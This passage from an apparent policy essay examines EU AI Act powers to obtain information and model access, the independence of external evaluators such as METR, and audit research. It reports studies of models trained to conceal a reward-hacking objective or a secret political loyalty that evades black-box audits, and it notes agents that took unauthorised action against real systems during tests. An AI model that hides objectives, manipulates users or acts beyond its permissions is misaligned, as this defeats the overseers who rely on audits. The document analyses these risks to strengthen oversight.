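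The agreed questions also limited what the investigation could establish. They were a sensible way to focus a short visit, but an investigator who finds an unexpected problem during the visit needs the right to pursue it. The Code leaves A and its evaluator to decide between themselves whether the evaluator has that right.

### Who pays, and who may publish

METR is unusually independent financially. It says it is funded mainly by donations, accepts no money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier companies. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the AI Office on loss-of-control risks. The Code does not require other evaluators to be this independent, and a commercial testing firm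 that hopes for repeat business from a provider has an obvious reason to be lenient.

An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still have personal ties to its staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

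Gyges goes too far in dismissing the arrangement altogether. METR has published harsh judgements on Anthropic's reports, which would be unlikely if friendship decided its conclusions. But Gyges is right about revocable access. An evaluator who needs to be invited back next year may soften a conclusion without being asked to, and readers could not tell from the published text.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to that of employees. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (Akinai, 2026), the METR team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk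 assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analyses.

The loss of the veto did not make the evidence public. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used its high level of access to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe the kinds of evidence removed.

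The terms have varied a good deal within one year. The table compares four of METR's assessments, starting with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* summarises the pilot's publication terms.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
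| Pilot at four companies | Internal models, their chains of thought and non-public evidence | Each company approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control |
| Investigation at OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, during six days on site | OpenAI could redact, but removed nothing important to the conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
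| Study of faster AI research at Anthropic | High access inside the company | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

An evaluator with deeper access sees more of what the company wants to keep secret, so deeper access may not give the public better evidence. Anthropic's reason for the redactions does not justify withholding the same evidence from the AI Office, which isn't a competitor and which the Act obliges to keep trade secrets confidential. A's contract with its evaluator should state that the evaluator may give the Office an unredacted report. Otherwise, A might cite confidentiality to leave a critical report out of its Model Report.

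### After a critical finding

METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report gives some idea of what criticism can achieve. The "Risks from automated R&D" section of Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR found that the survey was small and poorly framed, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The argument also left out the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully.

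METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the changes, so readers could see its objections to the uncorrected report.

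In this case, criticism improved a document about a model that customers were already using. The Code doesn't give external evaluators the power to delay a release. Even if an evaluator concludes that A's model seriously helps novices with a pathogen, A still decides whether to release it, unless the AI Office challenges the decision. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the Office's recent requests for information covered external evaluation, among other subjects.

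An economic model by Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, helps to explain why a provider might welcome evaluators and still do too little about risk. In the terms of the hiring example, A chooses how open to be to auditors and how much to spend on reducing harm. B then decides how closely to monitor the model. A's expected penalty is:

λF × (θ − e) × (p + Δ)

Here θ is the probability of harm if A does nothing, and e is the amount by which A reduces it. λF is the size of the penalty, p measures the evidence that A's openness and B's monitoring produce, and Δ measures the additional exposure from auditors who do not depend on A. Openness helps A win customers but makes a penalty more likely, so A is only as open as customers or certifiers require.

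In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 without precautions. It falls only to 0.37 if B would find it very hard to switch to another supplier and there are no independent audits. Easier switching reduces it to 0.27, and adding strong audit rights reduces it to zero. By their formula, audit rights alone would be enough in this example if Δ were at least about 0.42, however hard it was for B to switch.

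The numbers are illustrative, and no real company can reduce every risk to zero. The model also depends on a regulator acting on the evidence. But it provides a useful test for any outside evaluation: whether the evaluator can produce evidence that A cannot suppress and deliver it to someone who can penalise A. An evaluator who works on A's terms and publishes only what A permits adds little to Δ.

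### Audit duties in other laws

The EU already has stricter rules for auditors of large online platforms. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the platform meets its duties under that law, and the platform must give them access to all relevant data and premises.

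The platform chooses its auditor, as A does under the Code, but the law limits the choice. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous twelve months, and must commit not to do so in the following twelve. Its fee must not depend on the result, and it must not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justifies not doing so. It must later publish this report and the audit report, but may remove confidential information.

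The AI Office could apply most of this to models without waiting for better tests. It could ban success fees and set a deadline for A to answer an evaluator's findings without any agreement on how to measure loss of control. The Code's tests do have one advantage over the platform audits, because they normally take place before release, while an annual audit could come many months after it.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If A falls under that law, the AI Office could ask for the audit report as additional evidence about A's procedures.

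California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill that Congress has not adopted, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the newsletter Transformer. These evaluators would not depend on the company to invite them back. The closest equivalent under the AI Act is the Commission's power to appoint independent experts.

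*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU with nineteen jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. None of the nineteen legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Almost all the evaluation bodies in the study lack the power to act on their results.

### Grading how much an audit can assure

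Readers of an evaluator's report need to know how thorough the evaluation was. Financial auditors address this by distinguishing two levels of assurance. In giving "limited" assurance, they report that nothing they saw suggested a serious error. "Reasonable" assurance means they have done enough work to state a positive conclusion with high but not absolute confidence.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier AI. The lowest level involves an audit of particular systems over a limited period, while the highest involves continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

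METR's review of the August risk report would belong near the bottom of any scale that graded the strength of outside evaluations, because it relied on a document that Anthropic had written. The work inside OpenAI provides stronger evidence, but only about one incident. Even six evaluators with employee-like access might miss a deliberate deception if the company could keep them out of certain systems. Grades would stop a provider from advertising all of these as "independently evaluated" without distinguishing between them.

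The grade should describe the strength of the evidence rather than the safety of the model. A thorough audit that found a model dangerous would therefore get a higher grade than a superficial one that found it safe. Each risk should have its own grade, since an evaluator may have spent a month on biology and an afternoon on manipulation. The AI Office could start by asking every signatory to state, for each risk, what the evaluators could access, how many days they worked, what they requested and did not get, and who could edit their report. Most of this information already exists in contracts and emails.

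### Cost, secrecy and immature methods

Evaluations are expensive for a small company but cheap compared with training a frontier model. If five evaluators spent 20 business days on each of the Code's four named risks, at €1,500 per person per day, the total would be €600,000. A trained its model on 20,000 chips for 53 days, or about 25 million chip-hours, which would cost about €51 million at €2 an hour. The evaluations would add a little over 1% to that computing cost. A four-week delay to a release might cost A more than the evaluators' fees, but A can shorten the delay by giving them access to late versions of the model during training. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for support.

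Secrecy is a more serious objection, because every evaluator with access to an unreleased model is another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

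Evaluators can reduce this danger by limiting who knows what. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a code name. Evaluators can also work on the company's premises and computers, so that weights and transcripts never leave. But the company can then watch what they look at, and an evaluator investigating possible deception would not want the people under investigation to see each search. The Code bans analysing evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, but the ban does not clearly extend to searches of internal documents.

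Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, makes the best case that the methods are not ready. She argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is at an early stage, that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify. Testing can itself be dangerous. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

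These problems affect A's own tests just as much, so they are a poor reason to rely on A alone. Cotra argues that outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the evaluator. This seems right for loss of control, where a certificate would suggest a precision that no test has. For cyber offence or biology, evaluators can already do more, such as repeating A's experiment with new volunteers or setting the model tasks that A has never seen. If their results differ sharply from A's, the AI Office will know which claim to investigate first.

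## How the Commission obtains information and access

Suppose an outside evaluator repeats A's experiment with new volunteers, and this time the people who used the model do much better than those who had only a search engine. The AI Office now has good reason to doubt A's statement that the model gives no serious help with making a pathogen. It can talk to A, formally request information, or demand access to the model and run its own tests.

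### From conversation to formal request

The Office would normally begin with a technical compliance dialogue, a term the Act does not use. The closest legal basis is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*, which lets the Office take "the necessary actions" to monitor providers, including whether they follow the Code. A dialogue can be quick, since A's scientists could explain their scoring method in a call that afternoon. But A can also answer vaguely or take two months to answer.

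A formal request under Article 91 removes that freedom. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can request the documentation that A must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether A complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but A remains responsible for what they send.

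In the example, the Office might ask for all eighty transcripts, the scoring sheets, the instructions to the scorers, and proof of which version of the model the volunteers used. Because it has to specify what it wants, it may miss evidence it doesn't know about. If A abandoned an earlier experiment that had a worse result, a request about the published experiment would not cover it. The Office should therefore ask for every experiment on biological risk that A started during the model's development, including unfinished ones.

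The Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends a request. The main use of this dialogue is probably to find out which records exist and what the company calls them.

Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in companies that sign the Code, while other companies will have to answer more requests for information in more detail. He also suggests that the Office could send requests to every signatory as a routine check. This is a good idea because the Office could compare the answers, and receiving a request would no longer imply that a company is under suspicion. The Office sent its first requests in August 2026.

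### When the Commission may test a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model in two situations:

- It wants to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a systemic-risk model, "in particular" after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

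Before evaluating a model for compliance, the Office must request information and be able to explain why the answers were not enough. If A sent all eighty transcripts and they clearly supported its claim, A could object that the Office had no grounds for an evaluation. The Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk without requesting information first. It also doesn't have to wait for a Panel alert, the case Christoph mentions, because the Act says these evaluations may take place "in particular" after one. Christoph describes the Commission's powers as an escalating sequence, but the Office could go directly to evaluating a frontier model if it had evidence of a serious danger. It can evaluate a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk tier only to test for compliance.

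In both situations, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives. The Board cannot veto an evaluation, but the Act sets no deadline for its opinion, so a government that wants to protect a national company could argue for delay. The Office could reduce this problem by agreeing with the Board on a short standard consultation period before an urgent case arises.

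Article 92 also lets the Office hold a structured dialogue before it demands access, to ask about internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. The Office should use this dialogue to settle practical questions, such as where A keeps the weights and what software is needed to run them. It should be careful about revealing its planned tests, because A could prepare the model for them.

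If the Office goes ahead, its demand must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline for A to give access, and the fines for refusal.

### What access can include

Article 92 itself mentions access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention weights. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's powers began. Under Article 2 of that regulation, access may include:

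- use of the model through an API;
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define;
- the source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the "system state" while the model is running, which probably covers its internal calculations as well as its instructions and memory.

Access can also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the regulation does not limit it to that. In each decision, the Commission must specify what it wants and by when, and the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

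A notified body that assesses a high-risk product must exhaust all other reasonable means before it can get access to a model's parameters. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation sets that condition for the Commission, so it could ask for A's weights at the start of an evaluation. If A argued that an API would be enough for the particular test, the Commission would have to explain why it needed the weights, for example to find out whether a criminal who stole them could train away the model's refusals.

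The decision can also set minimum requirements for speed and volume. Without them, a provider could frustrate an evaluation by allowing too few requests. If the Office wanted the model to attempt 2,000 tasks a hundred times each, a limit of a hundred requests an hour would make this take nearly twelve weeks, even if each attempt needed only one request. The regulation also requires A to remove any technical or other constraints that would "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation. If the Office wants to measure the model's full ability, A's refusal filter could be such a constraint.

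The Commission can also require A to switch off logging that would record its access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If A could read the Office's test questions, it could train the next version to answer them well, or work out what the Office suspected. This protection is stronger than the one the Code gives external evaluators, because it leaves no record for A to misuse. The Code only bars the provider from storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission.

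A has a serious objection, because its logs also help it detect theft. Without them, A might not notice if someone took over an official's account and copied the weights. The regulation allows a compromise, since A has to switch off logging only "to the extent necessary". For example, A could keep an alarm that measures how much data leaves the building but does not record what the evaluators ask. The Commission could also keep its own detailed log and show it to A after a breach.

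The Commission would find it harder to confirm that A had switched off its logging. If it tests the model on A's servers through an ordinary API, it has to trust A. Commission engineers with access to the hosting infrastructure could check the configuration themselves. The Commission could avoid the problem by running a copy of the model on its own computers, but thieves could then target those computers too.

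### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Article 4 of the European Commission's regulation allows it to find them in several ways:

- It can publish a call for applications for a particular evaluation.
- It can use a call to create a standing list and later pick experts from the list without another procedure.
- It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly.
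- It can hire experts through the EU's ordinary procurement procedures.

The Office needs a standing list most, because a public call during an investigation would add weeks and might reveal to A which risk the Office was looking into. A Panel member could start sooner but might have other duties. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the Panel, requires the Commission to check whether an evaluation would compromise the member's impartiality in any current Panel task. If so, another member takes over that task.

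All these experts must be independent of AI providers. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider, and the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous twelve months. It must also consider whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before. Each expert must submit a declaration of interests.

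Paid work for a provider in the previous twelve months does not automatically disqualify an expert. If an expert tested a model for A eight months ago and earned €100,000, the Commission would have to take that contract into account, but could still appoint her if it concluded that she was independent. The bans on auditors of large online platforms are stricter and continue for a year after the audit. The regulation on AI models requires experts to remain independent only during their appointment, so an expert could finish evaluating A's model in June and join A's staff in July.

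The flexibility makes practical sense because few people can test a frontier model well, and many of them have had a contract with at least one developer, sometimes just to get access to its models. A strict ban on experts with such contracts might leave the Commission with experts who are independent but not very good. Even so, the Commission should rule out anyone with a recent paid contract with the company under investigation, and it could add a waiting period to the experts' own contracts.

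A provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment in response only if the provider's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This high standard of proof should stop providers from using objections to delay an evaluation. Experts must also have adequate information security, and the Commission can dismiss them if they fail to maintain it.

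### Whether these powers reach the training process

So far, everything the Commission can demand under Article 92 concerns the model. The supervisor may also want to know how A made it. A model might behave well in tests because A's training rewarded good behaviour, or because it rewarded behaviour that merely looked good to a scorer. The evidence would be in the training data, the intermediate versions that A saved during training, the logs and the reward signals (the scores used to strengthen some behaviour and weaken the rest).

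Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation mentions any of these. Article 2(4) of the regulation requires access to "all the elements of the general-purpose AI model concerned" that the evaluation needs, but the list includes only the infrastructure that hosts the model, not the infrastructure used to train it. A's lawyers could contrast this with Annex VII of the Act, which expressly gives notified bodies access to training, validation and testing data, and argue that the legislators deliberately left training data out of the rules for models.

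The phrase about employees is the Commission's best answer. Some of A's engineers can open the training logs, load an intermediate version of the model and search the data. If the Commission may have "all levels of access" that employees have, it could ask for an account with the same permissions. But the full sentence concerns access to the model, so A could reply that it covers only employees' access to the model, not to the rest of the company's network. A could add that an implementing regulation can only supply the details of the power in Article 92, not extend it. This is a strong argument, so the Commission would take a considerable risk by relying on the employee phrase alone to obtain training data.

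Intermediate versions are an easier case because the Commission treats everything built on one large training run as the same model, so a version saved halfway through is arguably an earlier stage of that model. "Source code" might also include the program that trained the model and calculated its rewards, although A could argue that the term covers only the code needed to run the model.

Article 91 is more promising for the remaining records because it covers information, not just the model. Annex XI, as reproduced on the website Prighter, requires A's technical file to describe the training process, the methods, the reasons and assumptions behind the main design choices, and what the model "is designed to optimise for". A could meet this requirement in a few pages. But the Commission can also ask for any additional information it needs to assess compliance, and Article 55 obliges A to assess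 risks from the model's development. If A states in its file that training never rewarded deception, the Commission can reasonably ask for the records that support this.

| What the supervisor wants | Best legal basis | What A could object |
|---|---|---|
| The released model's weights | Article 92 and the implementing regulation, which names weights | An API would be enough for this evaluation |
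| Intermediate versions | Article 92, because they are the same model | A never placed those versions on the market |
| The code that trained the model | Article 92, as "source code" | The term covers only the code that runs the model |
| Training logs and reward signals | Article 91, as additional information | The request is too broad, or a summary is enough |
| The training data | Article 91 together with Annex XI | Annex XI requires a description, not the data |

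Size would be a weak objection to handing over the training data. At roughly four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard drives. A would have a stronger argument that the Office does not need all the data. If the Office wanted to know whether A had removed papers on dangerous viruses, it could send A a list of search terms, or ask for a random sample of documents and the filter's code. A court might well ask why the Office needed the rest. Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because the Commission and its experts have a legal duty to protect them.

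The Commission can therefore probably obtain particular training records through narrow requests, but probably not unrestricted access to the whole training process. No court has decided the question, and lawyers are already disputing how far the Act extends. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports such a dispute over the AI Office's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. A provider could challenge a decision before the EU courts, but the decision would stay in force during the case unless a judge suspended it.

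The records may also no longer exist. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 lets the Commission order A to preserve its training logs. A company that routinely deletes old logs to save storage might destroy the best evidence months before anybody asks for it. The Commission could partly fix this in the next version of the Code by having signatories commit to keeping specified training records for as long as the model is on the market.

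### Premises and staff

The Commission has no power to inspect premises under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists the articles on supervising these models, which cover monitoring, alerts, information requests, evaluations, corrective measures and procedural rights, but not inspections. The Commission cannot compel an engineer to give an interview either. It can send A written questions under Article 91, and A will decide who drafts the answers. A may offer interviews during a dialogue, but it can choose which staff are interviewed and have a lawyer in the room.

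This is a significant weakness. An engineer who trained the model could quickly explain why a log stops on a certain date, and a hesitant answer might prompt another question. A written reply that lawyers have edited is much less useful here.

The AI Office can do more when it investigates an AI system that a company has built on its own model, such as A's chatbot. Its Omnibus powers let it enter premises in the EU and question staff. Under the text adopted by the European Union, it can also seal rooms and records during an inspection and order the company to retain data and documents. If the company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help and can call the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether the investigation is necessary.

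The Office might open a case about the chatbot to look for evidence about the model. An objection would probably cite recital 33 of the Omnibus, which states that the Office may not get around the limits of one power by relying on a related one. That passage concerns different powers over AI systems, so it does not settle whether the Office may use a chatbot case this way.

The Digital Services Act gives the Commission direct power to inspect the largest online platforms. Under *Article 76*, the Commission can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a platform's average daily worldwide turnover to make the platform submit to an inspection or supply correct information. Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* shows that these penalties can also apply to certain other people and businesses from which the Commission requests information. Article 91 of the AI Act covers only the provider. If A's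 cloud supplier or external evaluator had useful records, the Commission could ask for them but could not compel either to hand them over.

It is hard to see why a social network should face inspections when the developer of a systemic-risk model does not. The legislators added the rules for models late in the negotiations, which may explain the gap but doesn't justify it. An amendment could extend the Omnibus's inspection powers to model providers. This would help less with companies whose researchers and computers are all in the United States, since those powers cover only premises in the EU. For those companies, the Commission would still depend on remote access and fines for refusal.

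### Alerts, complaints and whistleblowers

The Commission also needs others to tell it which models to examine. Under *Article 90* of the Act, the Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier. The alert must set out the facts and the Panel's reasons.

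The European Commission's rules for the Panel require a majority of its members, at least 31 of the 60 experts, to approve an alert. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert, but this period starts only once the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information first. The Office must also inform the AI Board before it acts. *Recital 163*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but the rules let the Office decide whether to act at all.

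The Panel can seek confidential information from A only through the Commission. At least a third of its members, 20 if the Panel is full, must authorise the request. They must show that the rapporteur, the Panel member in charge of the task, could not complete it otherwise, and that they are asking for no more than necessary. If the Commission agrees and obtains the information, only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may see it. So 31 experts might have to vote on an alert when only three of them have read the most important evidence.

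This is defensible for trade secrets, but it favours alerts based on public evidence. The Panel can improve its chances by holding hearings with outside researchers, which any three members can request through the chair. A researcher who has found a way around A's safeguards could then present the results to the whole Panel without using A's confidential documents.

Company B, which builds its hiring tool on A's model, can complain to the Commission if it believes that A has breached Articles 53 to 55. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), B must give its name, explain why it qualifies and provide enough detail for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. If the Commission opens formal proceedings after B's complaint, it must let B comment before closing them.

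B may still prefer to keep quiet. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that a company accused in a complaint can get access to the file when it defends itself. A is B's supplier and could raise its prices or end the contract. B also sees only what the model does inside its own product. It can report that A failed to send documentation or changed the model without warning, but it will rarely know anything about A's tests for biological weapons.

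Members of the public and campaign groups have no equivalent channel for complaints about models. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to anyone, but it only covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises and expressly excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. A university researcher who discovers a dangerous ability in A's model can write to the Office or a Panel member, but the Act gives the letter no formal status.

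The most useful reports about training will probably come from A's own staff. The Commission's whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a provider, in any EU language and with supporting documents. According to PPC Land, the tool has a secure inbox where whistleblowers can follow their case and answer questions anonymously. An employee could use the tool to tell the Office about the abandoned experiment in the earlier example.

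An anonymous message is weak evidence on its own, since the sender may be mistaken or hold a grudge. But it can help the Office work out what to ask for. If the message includes the experiment's internal name and date, the Office can cite both in a request under Article 91. A would then have to hand over the results, contest the request or risk a fine for a false answer. The Office would have to word the request carefully, because a detail that only four people at A knew could expose the whistleblower.

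### Months of talks over Mythos

In 2026, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos, a frontier model that had caused concern because of its hacking abilities, before it had the power to compel anyone to provide such access. Anthropic had released the model only to a limited number of approved users, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), and the EU had to negotiate for access.

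On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports five months of negotiations, which would have begun in April. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised access three months before ENISA got it. The Commission gained its power to demand access on 2 August, after Anthropic's promise but before ENISA got access. The approaching date may have encouraged Anthropic to cooperate, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

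ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is evaluating the cyber capabilities and security defences of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). BDM reports that ENISA is also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it was in contact with the Commission about the AI Act (*EU Begins Enforcing AI Act, Expanding Oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*).

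Through this kind of cooperation, ENISA learns what attackers may soon be able to do, and the companies get help from people who know Europe's networks. But negotiated access lets the company influence the timing and decide which version to share. Nieuws.nl reports that ENISA did not yet have access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1. If an agency needs five months to get access to one version, the developer may already have moved on to the next. In a decision under Article 92, the Commission would choose the model, the form of access and the deadline.

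The Commission might have had trouble using Article 92 for a model with such a limited release. The duties for model providers apply once a company places a model on the EU market. Supplying it commercially to a few approved customers in the EU should count, because the definition sets no minimum number. But if a company excluded all European customers, it could argue that the Commission had no right to examine the model. Criminals who stole the weights, or who got access through a customer elsewhere, could still use the model to attack European hospitals and power grids.

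## What each level of access can establish about safety

The Commission must state in each decision what access it wants and why, so it needs to know what it could learn from each of four levels. With black-box access, the supervisor can send inputs to A's model and read its outputs. At the second level, A also provides the reasoning it hides from customers and a version of the model without safeguards. With weight access, the supervisor can run the model, examine its internal workings and train it further. Training-process access covers the data, intermediate versions of the model, logs, reward signals and staff.

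Researchers define the levels of access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts access to hidden reasoning and to versions without safeguards as black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data and logs in a category called "outside-the-box". A decision or contract should therefore list the items the developer must provide instead of relying on a label. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical black-box investigator as an external regulator, who needs the developer's cooperation to see anything more.

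| Access | A claim it can confirm | A claim it can refute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model refuses the requests on a given list | "The model never gives dangerous instructions" | Rare failures, and abilities that refusals hide |
| Hidden reasoning and a version without safeguards | Refusals, not ignorance, explain a low test score | "The model is safe because it lacks the ability" | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
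| Weights | The supervisor tested one exact, identifiable file | "A thief could not easily remove the refusals" | What the model would do in situations nobody tested |
| Training process | A filtered specified material out of the data | "We never rewarded the model for how its reasoning looked" | What the model learned from harmless-looking data |

### Audits of models with a planted flaw

If an auditor finds no flaws in a real frontier model, nobody can tell whether the model has none or the auditor missed them. Researchers get around this by training a flaw into a model and asking people to look for it without telling them what it is.

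The best-known experiment of this kind is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They taught a model about errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model came to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three found the objective. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the team that failed had only API access. The successful teams used unusual prompts, searches of the data and interpretability tools, which try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and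 colleagues, took the three teams' success as the starting point for a much larger test.

This result supports the case for deeper access, but only weakly. Even if every team had the same 75% chance of success, there would be about a one in ten chance that only the API team failed. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped.

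Planted flaws are an imperfect substitute for real ones. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared test models that researchers had trained in different ways, and found that some had lost much of their ordinary conversational ability when they gained the flaw. Among 19 such models, an interpretability tool called the logit lens, which shows which words are becoming likely outputs partway through a model's calculation, worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool's success rate in these experiments therefore depends partly on how researchers built the test models, and the supervisor can't assume the same rate for A's model.

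### Black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which predates the Act's rules for models, argued against relying on black-box access alone. As Charnock and colleagues summarise the problem, testers can't cover the vast number of possible inputs by sampling, and black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the necessary minimum, because it yields evidence about the actual system under audit and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since an audit needs black-box tests to examine more than paperwork but can miss a great deal if it uses nothing else.

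In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to encourage users to take extreme, harmful action in favour of one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. The models did so in about 70% of conversations with such users, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user did not express such views.

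Auditors then tried five black-box techniques on each model, with 30 responses per technique. The auditors detected nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they knew what kind of user would trigger it. An automated auditing program that held longer conversations did no better. Once the auditors knew which politician the model favoured, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of responses from one model, though most techniques still found little or nothing. An anonymous tip from an employee could therefore help the AI Office more than a larger budget for random prompts.

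The samples were small. Thirty responses without a detection are compatible with a true detection rate of up to 9.5%, so an auditor who kept trying might have succeeded. The models were also fairly small, and their flaw was artificial. But the auditors knew to look for a hidden loyalty, and the supervisor of a real model would not.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the supervisor runs 10,000 tests on A's model and sees no failures. If the model fails with probability p on each test, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which that chance is 5%:

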